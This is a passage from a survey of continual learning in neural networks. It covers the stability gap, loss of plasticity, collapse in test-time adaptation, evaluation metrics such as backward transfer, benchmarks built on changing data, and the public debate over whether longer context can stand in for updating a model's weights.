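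Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same effect in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents learned to balance a pole in three tasks, each of which scrambled the sensor readings in a different fixed way. They kept training on every earlier task as they learned new ones. With all four learning algorithms, performance on an old task still dropped sharply after at least one switch. The results were averaged over 50 runs, with tests as often as every 15 steps.

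For two of the algorithms, Pusch and colleagues found that weights on the straight line between the solutions before and after a switch performed nearly as well on the first task as the solutions themselves. As in the two-weight model, training did not follow an available path that would have largely preserved performance on the first task. For the other two algorithms, performance on that task also dropped along the straight line.

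Optimizers with momentum, which keep moving in the direction of past gradients, can make the gap worse. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports that these optimizers overshoot at task switches and that clearing the stored momentum often reduces the drop. Leftover momentum cannot be the whole cause, because Pusch and colleagues cleared it at each switch and still found the gap. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) substantially reduced the drop by gradually raising the weight of new examples from zero, which fits the explanation based on unequal gradients.

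Measuring the gap requires testing old tasks every few updates after a switch and reporting the lowest score. Final average accuracy is a poor substitute. In a test with rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points, while the average minimum fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. The gap matters most when a system is in use while it learns. A developer can avoid exposing users to the drop by training a copy offline and releasing it only after it has recovered.

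### Losing the ability to learn

Retention tests measure stability, so they cannot show whether a network has lost plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured plasticity directly by training networks on a long series of tasks of similar difficulty. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two ImageNet categories, such as cats and houses, and was tested on new photos of them. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear classifier, and some did worse.

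A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize 100 categories of small photos, adding five categories at a time and continuing to train it on all the earlier ones. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The older network did better at first, but fell behind after 40 categories and ended about 5% less accurate.

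The problem also appeared when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so that data can shift even when the agent's surroundings do not.

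Many units in the networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A common type of unit outputs zero when its weighted input is negative. Its gradient is then also zero, so training on those inputs cannot make it active again. The remaining units became less diverse, and in the walking experiment the weights kept growing.

Two remedies followed from these observations. A penalty on large weights often preserved plasticity. Continual backpropagation, which regularly assigns new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used units, did so more reliably and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-category experiment. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the loss of plasticity worse.

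Language models also lose plasticity, but the effect measured so far is much smaller. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each cycle, it trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. The score was the area under the copy's loss curve on held-out Vietnamese text, so slower learning gave a higher score.

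All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The larger ones first became faster, by more than 1.5% for the largest. The decline began after roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1,800 per parameter. Some developers train small models for far longer than that, but a billion parameters is three times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

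Evidence from ordinary pretraining is roughly consistent with the prediction. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that models with a billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than about 2 trillion tokens. The multilingual study also found a decline in three small models trained on a mix of all eight languages, so the decline can occur without abrupt changes of task.

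Dormant units do not explain the loss of plasticity in language models. Their share rose in the models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, but it did not rise after the fifth cycle in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three. Neither weight growth nor changes in the attention heads consistently tracked the loss.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, made pretrained models improve more when fine-tuned. A model that scored worse after pretraining could therefore end up better after fine-tuning, so choosing between pretrained models by their current scores can mean choosing the one that learns less well.

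To detect loss of plasticity, researchers can train a copy of the model on a new task with a fixed training budget and compare its progress with that of an earlier version or a newly initialized network. The test task should stay the same across comparisons, because slower progress on a later task may only mean that the task is harder.

### Collapse while adapting without labels

Some systems keep learning after release, from inputs whose correct answers nobody supplies. This is called test-time adaptation. A widely used method, Tent, adjusts a few of a classifier's weights to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

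H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is low when the model is confident. If a camera-trap classifier gives a foggy photo a 60% chance of being a fox and a 40% chance of being a badger, Tent pushes it towards certainty that the animal is a fox, whether or not that is right. This often helps at first, because the most likely answer tends to be correct. But the model also becomes more confident in its mistakes, and it could minimise entropy perfectly by giving the same confident answer to every photo.

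In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed that common tests were too short to reveal the resulting collapse, which they defined as accuracy falling below that of the same model without adaptation. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), has streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photos, ten times as many as the earlier standard test. One type of corruption gradually replaces another, while difficulty for an unadapted model stays roughly constant. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50.

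| Method | Earlier test | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA, which learns from an average of its past weights | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive predictions | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which adds a penalty for moving from the original weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb, which restores the original weights every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

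ETA had the second-best result on the earlier test and the worst on the longer one. RDumb uses the same training objective as ETA, so the periodic resets account for most of the difference between ETA's 1.1% and RDumb's 38.9%. EATA avoided collapse here, but it collapsed when the model was a vision transformer instead, scoring 38.5% compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

Learning from an average of past weights only delays the collapse. A "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model, and each update moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's. With the usual setting, the original model's share of the teacher after n updates is 0.999ⁿ, which is under 1% after 5,000 updates. The student's errors therefore enter the teacher, and the teacher's answers get worse.

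Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested test-time adaptation on a sequence of corrupted photos. With CoTTA's training objective alone, accuracy was 27.3% on a single pass but averaged 7.9% over 20 repetitions. With a teacher that never changed, the figures were 28.8% and 31.3%. In a test of the full CoTTA method, a teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but was well behind it after 100.

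Resets and fixed teachers both work by keeping a permanent link to the original model, but resets also discard useful adaptation. More elaborate methods reportedly outperform RDumb. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, gained 2 to 3 points on the medium version of CCC by resetting when the model's predictions showed signs of harmful drift, instead of at fixed intervals. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports lower error than RDumb on four datasets at every reset frequency tested.

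Detecting collapse requires running both the adapting model and a frozen copy of the original on a labelled test stream at least as long as the planned period of use. The labels are only for scoring and must be withheld from the adapting model. Average accuracy over the whole stream can hide a late collapse, so the two models have to be compared through to the end.

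## The argument for testing learners on changing data

Some methods of test-time adaptation collapsed only when researchers tested them for ten times as long as usual. Many researchers now make a more general argument, that evaluators should follow a learning system through a series of changes instead of scoring it once:

1. The data that a system meets after release change over time.
2. One score for a frozen model on a fixed test set shows neither how much accuracy the model will lose when the data change nor whether it can recover by learning.
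3. Updating the model can cause new losses.
4. Evaluators should therefore test a system repeatedly as it goes through a sequence of changes.

Few people doubt that data change after a model's release. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further with their "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, it holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximate picture of it. It is also hard to dispute that fixed tests can't show whether a model would recover from a change, since the model is frozen. Updates do cause models to forget, and they also reduce robustness and learning ability in ways that retention tests miss.

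The conclusion also depends on the system learning after release. If its owner never updates it and it stores nothing between uses, testing it on several kinds of shifted data may be enough.

### What older tests lack

The argument for testing learners on changing data was traditionally about forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a review from August 2026, describes a field that has moved beyond forgetting to study how the abilities of models and agents grow over their lifetimes.

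In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026), the lead author of *Continual Learning Bench*, points out that in existing tests, language models usually start each question with no record of earlier ones, so nothing they learn from one question can help with the next.

Tests that present data in sequence have other gaps. Tests of forgetting often give little weight to how much data the model needed to learn. Tests of memory measure whether a model can recall a fact from a long conversation, but not whether remembering it improves the model's later work. Pretraining data also covers so much that researchers struggle to find tasks that are new to frontier models.

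Asawa argues that a sequence of tasks tests learning only if the tasks share some structure the system can discover, the system gets feedback, and more training beforehand could not have made the learning unnecessary. Putting existing questions in a row isn't enough, because solving one mathematics contest problem need not help with the next. In one of his benchmark's tasks, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. Once it has worked out what a column means, it can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes format, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

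Other benchmark builders make similar arguments. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) argues that general tests score agents on separate problems, while showing lasting improvement requires a sustained sequence. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. It gives an agent a series of projects and measures how work on earlier ones affects its starting point, exploration and results on later ones.

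### Good rankings and full retraining

Sequences take a lot of work and computation to build and run, and they may be redundant where fixed tests already rank models correctly. Miller and colleagues found that fixed tests do this for many shifts. Someone choosing among frozen models can therefore often rely on a fixed test, though many shifts are exceptions.

But users can't tell from a correct ranking how far accuracy will fall, and a ranking of frozen models may not match a ranking of learners. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher overall than the newer Claude Opus 4.7 when both kept their full history in context. The 95% confidence intervals for their overall scores did not overlap, but the intervals for their gains from experience did. This is only a hint that the two rankings differ, since the overall scores also depend on how well each model did without experience.

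A second objection is that developers can avoid forgetting by retraining a model on all its old data plus the new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 overview, describes this as the standard way to update a language model, but expensive and slow. Retraining also requires developers to have kept the old data. Even having all the data doesn't guarantee success. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned their model on every earlier photo from a camera, it got worse.

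Some information doesn't exist until the system is in use. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same coding problem, but cannot rerun an election or a court case a thousand times. The details of how a particular company works are also hard to learn in advance.

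*Continual Learning Bench* answers the retraining objection by excluding tasks that a model could master through general training. This makes it a better test of learning, but it cannot show how common such tasks are in ordinary use. A more general reply is to run the same test on a model retrained on all the data after each change and on one that makes small updates, counting the cost of each. If the retrained model does better at an acceptable cost, continual learning is unnecessary for that job.

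### The dispute over how hard the problem is

Developers may also be able to give a frozen model a longer context or a store of notes instead of updating its weights. They would still need to test the system on changing data, because notes can go out of date. But they could worry much less about forgetting caused by weight updates.

The current public dispute over whether this is enough began in June 2025. After spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, Patel (2025) wrote that the models lack basic abilities needed for humanlike work. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge, huge problem" and, according to Transformer, did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the podcast several months later.

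Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had replied to Patel's criticism on 30 July, on the Big Technology Podcast (2025), arguing that language models could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He also said that context could in principle grow to 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime, and that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, Transformer reports.

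Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that such optimism was inconsistent with AI companies training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. This training would make little sense if a model that could learn these skills on the job were close.

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, in February 2026, Amodei told Patel that broad training and learning in context might together be enough. He said that a million tokens can hold days of human learning and that coding models already learn a codebase by reading it. Patel replied that a codebase is a form of external memory, which many other jobs may lack, and that people report worse performance with very long contexts. Amodei suggested that this could happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than it later has to handle, and described longer contexts as an engineering problem. He also saw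 a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning in a single model within one or two years.

Patel still held the same view of notes on 7 August 2026, when *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone through a line of students who have never played it. Each student tries once and leaves written advice for the next, but no amount of advice would let a later student play well at the first attempt. The analogy is stronger for skills that depend on practice than for knowledge people can write down, such as what a database column means.

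Douglas's forecast looks doubtful. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* still described continual learning as a key challenge for current agent software, although public tests don't cover unreleased systems. Amodei's forecast runs to early 2028. Sutton is more confident than either of them and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the main evidence for that method, from Dohare and colleagues, is about loss of plasticity, so it doesn't establish a cure for forgetting.

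Patel's human video editors learn his tastes over several months, which suggests a way to test part of the dispute. Someone could give an AI editor six months of feedback from one client, then compare its work with that of a copy that had received none. If a frozen model with a long context improved as much as a human editor does, Amodei would be right about that job.

### When context is enough and when weights must change

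*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways of learning under four kinds of change. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with extended reasoning turned off.

Two of the methods leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a written playbook of advice. Four methods update all the weights: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a version of self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and GRPO and SDPO, which train the model on its own attempts. The last two compress context into small or temporary weight changes.

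The first experiment trained the model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. The second used both facts that changed and facts that stayed the same between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. In the third, the model read annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The fourth used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The Wikipedia results in the table are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall.

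| What changed | Editing the prompt | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects |
| Individual facts | GEPA rose from 0.18 to 0.24 on changed facts but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on stable ones | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model; SDFT fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on stable facts |
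| A weak trend over years | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years | SDFT reached about 62% on later years, from around 50%; GRPO got worse |
| The state of an email program | ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40.0% |

A written playbook helped with the email program, where lessons from one attempt can apply directly to another. Editing the prompt also produced the largest gains on changed facts. But it did badly when the useful signal was weak and spread over thousands of pages of reports, because GEPA added generic financial advice. SDFT did better on the reports, perhaps because training can accumulate many small adjustments that nobody could write down as rules.

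No method of updating the weights worked in every setting. SDFT ties the model to its own earlier predictions, which helped it accumulate weak evidence but also seems to have made outdated facts harder to replace. The study calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, doing well when the reward clearly identified the right answer and badly when share prices made the reward noisy.

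The experiments don't fully support the study's conclusion that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these settings, because none of the eight methods kept the full history in context or looked up the relevant Wikipedia page. GEPA worsened answers about stable facts because it chose prompts only by their scores on changed facts. A system that stored each fact separately could replace one without affecting the others. In *Continual Learning Bench*, keeping the full history did better than several more elaborate memory systems, including ACE.

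Other details limit the comparison. The study's SDFT uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, rather than a copy that has seen an example answer. In the share-price test, the average for later years covers fewer years as training proceeds, so part of the rise to 62% may come from which years remained. The email test compared models of different sizes, and the smaller one learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts rather than from its own experience.

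The results support the narrower claim that context is likely to be enough when the lesson is explicit, fits in the available space, and can be retrieved when needed. The case for updating weights is stronger when the lesson is a skill or a faint pattern across many examples. Even then, success on tasks seen so far is a poor guide to performance on future ones. On the annual reports, ACE did better on past years but failed to predict later ones.

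### Checking a system that keeps changing

A model that keeps learning is harder to certify. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says that people trust current models partly because their weights stay the same, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that learned continuously might behave differently for different users. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the CoLLAS conference, argues that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model. Users could also teach a learning model bad behaviour, deliberately or by accident.

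These are good reasons to hesitate before releasing such a system, but they make repeated testing more necessary if someone does release one. Freezing a model doesn't remove the problem, since its error rate can still change when the data change. Developers can train updates offline and release them as new frozen versions, which at least gives inspectors a fixed model to check.

Patel argues that a single check before release will make little sense once companies update their models daily, and proposes monthly or quarterly inspections instead. Quarterly inspections would still leave about 90 daily updates between checks. The stability gap shows that a model can lose an old ability and regain it in far less than three months. A developer would therefore need to run automatic tests after each update and be able to restore the previous version, as well as carry out occasional deeper inspections.

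Passing a benchmark sequence also would not show that every model an updating method might produce is safe. The result covers one set of experiences, often in only a few orders, and users will supply others. A sequence can still reveal that the method is unsafe.

### Learning quickly without resisting change

A test that measures how much a system gains from experience can also favor one that performs poorly without it. Suppose one system scores 20 out of 100 when evaluators erase its experience between tasks and 60 when they let it keep that experience. A second system scores 80 without experience and 85 with it. The first gains 40 points and the second only 5, yet most users would prefer the second.

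*Continual Learning Bench* found something similar. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad achieved 18.2% of the improvement available to it, close to the 19.5% for Opus 4.7 with its full history. But its overall score was only 3.5% of the way from a fixed reference model's score to the maximum, compared with 10.2% for Opus. On the database task, the top-ranked system often failed completely without experience, and much of its gain from experience came from avoiding those failures.

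Asawa accepts the objection and says that gain does not replace reward, the score a system earns on its tasks. He recommends comparing systems on gain, reward and cost together.

Even those three figures can fail to show a sharp drop after each change, because reward is usually summed over the whole sequence. A camera-trap network that fails for a week after every change and then recovers could get the same total as one that stays moderately accurate throughout. To tell them apart, evaluators need to report the score just before each change, the score just after it and before any new learning, and the amount of data the system needs to recover.

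## Scoring a network trained on a sequence of tasks

When an image classifier is trained on a sequence of tasks, its score depends heavily on how much it is told at test time about which task each image belongs to. Suppose the conservation group trains one network on several valleys in turn. If each test photo comes with the name of its valley, the network only has to choose among the species that live there. Without the name, it may have to choose among all the species it has learned.

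### One dataset, three settings

In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this help using MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They split the digits into five tasks (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9) and trained a small network on one pair at a time. After training on the last pair, they tested the network on all five pairs.

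In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with its task number, so for a picture of a 2 the network only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, test images come without task numbers, and the network only has to decide whether each digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. In class-incremental learning, test images also come without task numbers, but the network must choose among all ten digits.

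| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.5% | 55.2% | 19.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 97.7% | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.0% | 24.2% |
| Replay of 1,100 stored images | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Training on all the digits together | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

A network that recognised 8s and 9s almost perfectly, but labelled every other digit an 8 or a 9, would average just under 20% accuracy across the five pairs. In the class-incremental setting, plain training and EWC also averaged just under 20%.

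van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that class-incremental learning combines two problems: choosing between the classes within a task, and working out which task an image belongs to. The second is often the harder one, because the network never sees classes from different tasks together. Training on 8s and 9s gives it no chance to learn how a 9 differs from a 4. Each step also lowers the scores of the eight absent digits, much as training on Korean lowered the scores of English words in Han and colleagues' experiments.

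Replay supplies the missing comparisons, and 1,100 images, less than 2% of the training set, were enough. They use no more memory than the extra values that one version of EWC must store. When Hsu and colleagues compressed the images, 4,400 fitted in the same space and class-incremental accuracy rose to 95.6%.

High scores in the task-incremental setting are weaker evidence of progress. If the task is always known, a developer can train a separate network for each one and avoid forgetting entirely. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the challenge is then to do better than those separate networks in accuracy or in the resources used.

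### The accuracy matrix

A final average can hide opposite failures. A network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one that scores 100% and then 0%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, therefore proposed testing a network on every task after each stage of training. Write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here are invented figures for three tasks:

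| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 70% | 88% | |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

A = (60 + 75 + 86) / 3 = 73.7%

Backward transfer is the average change on each earlier task since the network first learned it. For T tasks,

B = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over every task j before the last

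which here is (−30 − 13)/2 = −21.5 points.

A network that changes little with each new task might reach 70% on task 1, 66% on task 2 and 65% on task 3, while its accuracy on earlier tasks stays the same. Its backward transfer is zero, the best possible result for a network that never improves on old tasks. Its final average is only 67%, because it learned none of the tasks well.

The diagonal of the matrix shows the difference. The mean of R(j, j), called learning accuracy, is 88% for the first learner and 67% for the cautious one. Writing L for learning accuracy,

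A = L + ((T − 1)/T) × B

For the first learner, this is 88 − ⅔ × 21.5 = 73.7. Any two of these scores determine the third, but backward transfer alone doesn't measure how much the network learned. The cautious learner could still be the better choice for someone who mostly needs task 1, where its final score is ten points higher.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on a sequence of 20 tasks, each using digits rotated by a different angle, and showed them each example once. Twenty separate networks, one per task and each with a twentieth of the usual hidden units, had zero backward transfer but averaged only 56% accuracy. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which uses stored examples to correct its updates, averaged 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points.

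A single network without such protection averaged 53%, with a backward transfer of −8 points. Training it for five passes through each task instead of one lowered its average to 43% and its backward transfer to −40 points. The formula above implies that its learning accuracy rose from about 61% to 81%, but the additional forgetting outweighed that gain.

Forgetting scores from different papers may not be comparable, even when the underlying accuracies are the same. In their study of robot control, Ruiz and colleagues average each task's loss over all later checkpoints. In the first matrix, task 1 has lost 20 points at one checkpoint and 30 at the next, for an average of 25, and task 2 has lost 13. They count the last task's loss as zero and divide by the number of tasks:

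(25 + 13 + 0) / 3 = 12.7 points

Dividing by only the two tasks the network had time to forget would give 19.0. The same matrix therefore gives a loss of 21.5 points under one definition and 12.7 under another. Most of the difference comes from counting the last task, which matters less in long sequences. With ten tasks, as in the robot study, counting the last one lowers the figure by a tenth.

Forward transfer uses the cells above the diagonal, which the example left empty. It measures how well the network does on a task just before training on it, compared with a network that has random weights:

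F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(i − 1, i) − bᵢ], summed over every task i after the first

where bᵢ is the untrained network's accuracy on task i. Suppose that every task has two equally common classes, so bᵢ is 50%. If the first learner scores 56% on task 2 before training on it, and 60% on task 3, forward transfer is +8 points.

This measures a head start, so it doesn't detect when a network starts at 50% but learns the new task unusually fast. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often than once per task, which turns each column of the matrix into a learning curve. This would also reveal the stability gap.

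None of these scores measures robustness. For that, evaluators can fill in a second matrix using altered versions of the same tasks, such as photos in different light. Suppose that the first learner's results on altered data are:

| | Task 1, altered | Task 2, altered | Task 3, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 75% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 45% | 73% | |
| After training on task 3 | 25% | 50% | 71% |

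On altered data, the diagonal averages 73%, 15 points below the diagonal of the original matrix. This gap is due to ordinary distribution shift, since the network has only just learned each task. After the final task, the average on altered data is 48.7%, and the gap has grown to 25 points. The extra 10 points are robustness that the network lost while learning later tasks.

Ruiz and colleagues used both kinds of matrix to detect the collapse in their robot-control model, but this approach requires more testing. For ten tasks, filling the diagonal and everything below it takes 55 tests, and adding seven kinds of alteration raises the number to 440.

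### From scrambled digits to dated photos and text

Early benchmarks made task sequences by editing a fixed dataset. Researchers split the MNIST digits into pairs (split MNIST) or shuffled their pixels differently for each task (permuted MNIST), as in the first tests of EWC. Permuted MNIST is a poor test of whether learning accumulates, because images shuffled in different ways have few features in common. Hsu and colleagues also found that it was generally easier than split MNIST for simple methods.

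Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) used real video instead in *CORe50*. They filmed 50 household objects, including cups, scissors and remote controls, in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, and kept three sessions for testing. When each stage of training added new footage of all 50 objects, a network trained on one session after another stayed almost as accurate as one retrained on all the footage so far, but only with careful tuning of the learning rate and training time. The network completely forgot earlier objects when each stage introduced new ones instead.

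A third version mixed new objects with new footage of familiar ones in 79 small batches. Lomonaco and Maltoni's own method, which freezes the early layers and keeps separate final-layer weights for each object, reached about half the accuracy of retraining on all the data. As with the digits, sequential training does much less damage when all the classes keep appearing.

CLOC, from 2021, has about 39 million Flickr photos in chronological order, and the network must predict which of about 700 regions each one comes from. The photos arrive in small batches. The network predicts the regions for each batch before training on it, and the accuracy of these predictions is called its "online accuracy".

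*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can do well on this score without looking at the photos. Its "blind classifier" gives the most common answer among the last ten photos and scored 17% on CLOC. On a set of landmark photos with 10,788 classes, repeating the previous photo's answer scored 50%, while random guessing would score 0.01%. Neighbouring photos often show the same place, probably because people upload several pictures from one trip together.

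Networks can exploit these runs too. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the final layer of a pretrained network on the most recent photos. The network reached 27% online accuracy on CLOC and 82% on the landmarks, but only 1% and 5% on a test of retention across the whole stream. They proposed testing on photos slightly further in the future, using the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does little better than chance. On this measure, methods designed to retain old knowledge adapted best.

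The finding makes later results on CLOC harder to interpret. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) almost doubled the best earlier average accuracy, but it used the ordinary online score, which doesn't remove short-term correlations, so some of the gain may come from better use of runs of similar answers.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets that change gradually over the years and uses them for six prediction tasks. Models trained on earlier years did worse on later ones in every case. The table shows results for ordinary training, measured by area under the curve for hospital deaths and by accuracy for the other tasks.

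| Task | Years seen in training | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in school yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of research papers, from their titles | 53.8% | 45.9% |

None of the other methods, including those designed for continual learning, consistently beat ordinary training. Fine-tuning on the data in date order raised accuracy on later research papers from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered accuracy on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. These scores come from frozen models, so they measure robustness to changes in the data. A second version of the benchmark updates the model at each date and tests it on the next few dates.

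Knowing the order of past data may not help much if a model is judged only on current data. In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) built short sequences of altered images and scored models only on the last step, which had few training examples. Pooling all the older data and then fine-tuning on the last step tended to work well, and methods that used the order did no better. They also included a test on yearbook portraits to check the relevance to real changes.

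The largest of these benchmarks use timestamped data from the web. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) tests models that match images with captions. It gives each update a fixed amount of computation and compares the results with retraining from scratch. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models, using 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024.

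Their main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it on about 3 billion tokens from each later month. They tested the updated models on held-out text from past, current and future months. Some months' text is harder to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of a reference model trained on the whole period. The table gives the difference in nats, and lower is better.

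| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain monthly updates | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, equal shares for all months so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay for half of each update, with a falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Plain updates gave the best results on the current month but caused the most forgetting. Using half of each update for replay performed nearly as well as retraining when tested on older months, and better on current and future ones, with 2.6 times less computation. Giving every month an equal share of each update had worked well in *TiC-CLIP*, which had a tenth as many steps, but over 114 months it leaves too little room for new text. By the hundredth month, only 1% of each update is new.

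The comparison favours frequent updates, because a model retrained every two years goes out of date between retrainings. But when Li and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of tokens up to the same date, the freshly retrained one did better.

They also use "backward transfer" for the average in the "older months" column, which measures performance on those months rather than the change since the network learned each one. Averaging the cells below the diagonal of the invented matrices in the same way gives 68.3% for the first learner and 68.7% for the cautious one, a difference of 0.4 points, compared with 21.5 points under the usual definition.

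Replaying old web pages improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library released in 1995. It worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, since much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on how fast a subject changes, which a single average over the web does not show.

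More recent sequences come from particular uses of AI, such as camera traps (Jeon and colleagues, 2026) and robot tasks (Ruiz and colleagues, 2026).

### Artificial boundaries and banned data

Yao and colleagues object that many popular benchmarks have hand-made tasks with abrupt changes between them, unlike the gradual changes in their own data. Some methods depend on these task boundaries. EWC, for example, needs a signal that a task has ended before it can set its penalties, and a camera-trap network gets no such signal when summer turns into autumn.

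van de Ven and colleagues reply that clear boundaries let researchers study one aspect of the problem at a time. They also describe a "task-free" alternative, in which each example comes from a mixture of the underlying tasks:

π₁D₁ + π₂D₂ + … + π_T D_T

D₁ is the distribution for task 1, and π₁ is the current probability of drawing an example from it. Gradually changing each task's probability removes the boundaries between tasks while letting the experimenter control the sequence. Experimenters don't have that control with natural data, and the blind classifier shows that such data can contain accidental cues of their own.

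A second criticism concerns limits on storage. *Continual Learning* (2023) examined 77 papers from four leading conferences and found that most allowed methods to store very little old data, while few discussed the cost of computation. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) calculated that storing CLEAR, one of the larger image datasets in the field, costs about 2 cents a month, while training a model on it continually costs about $100, so a strict storage limit saves a company with those costs almost nothing.

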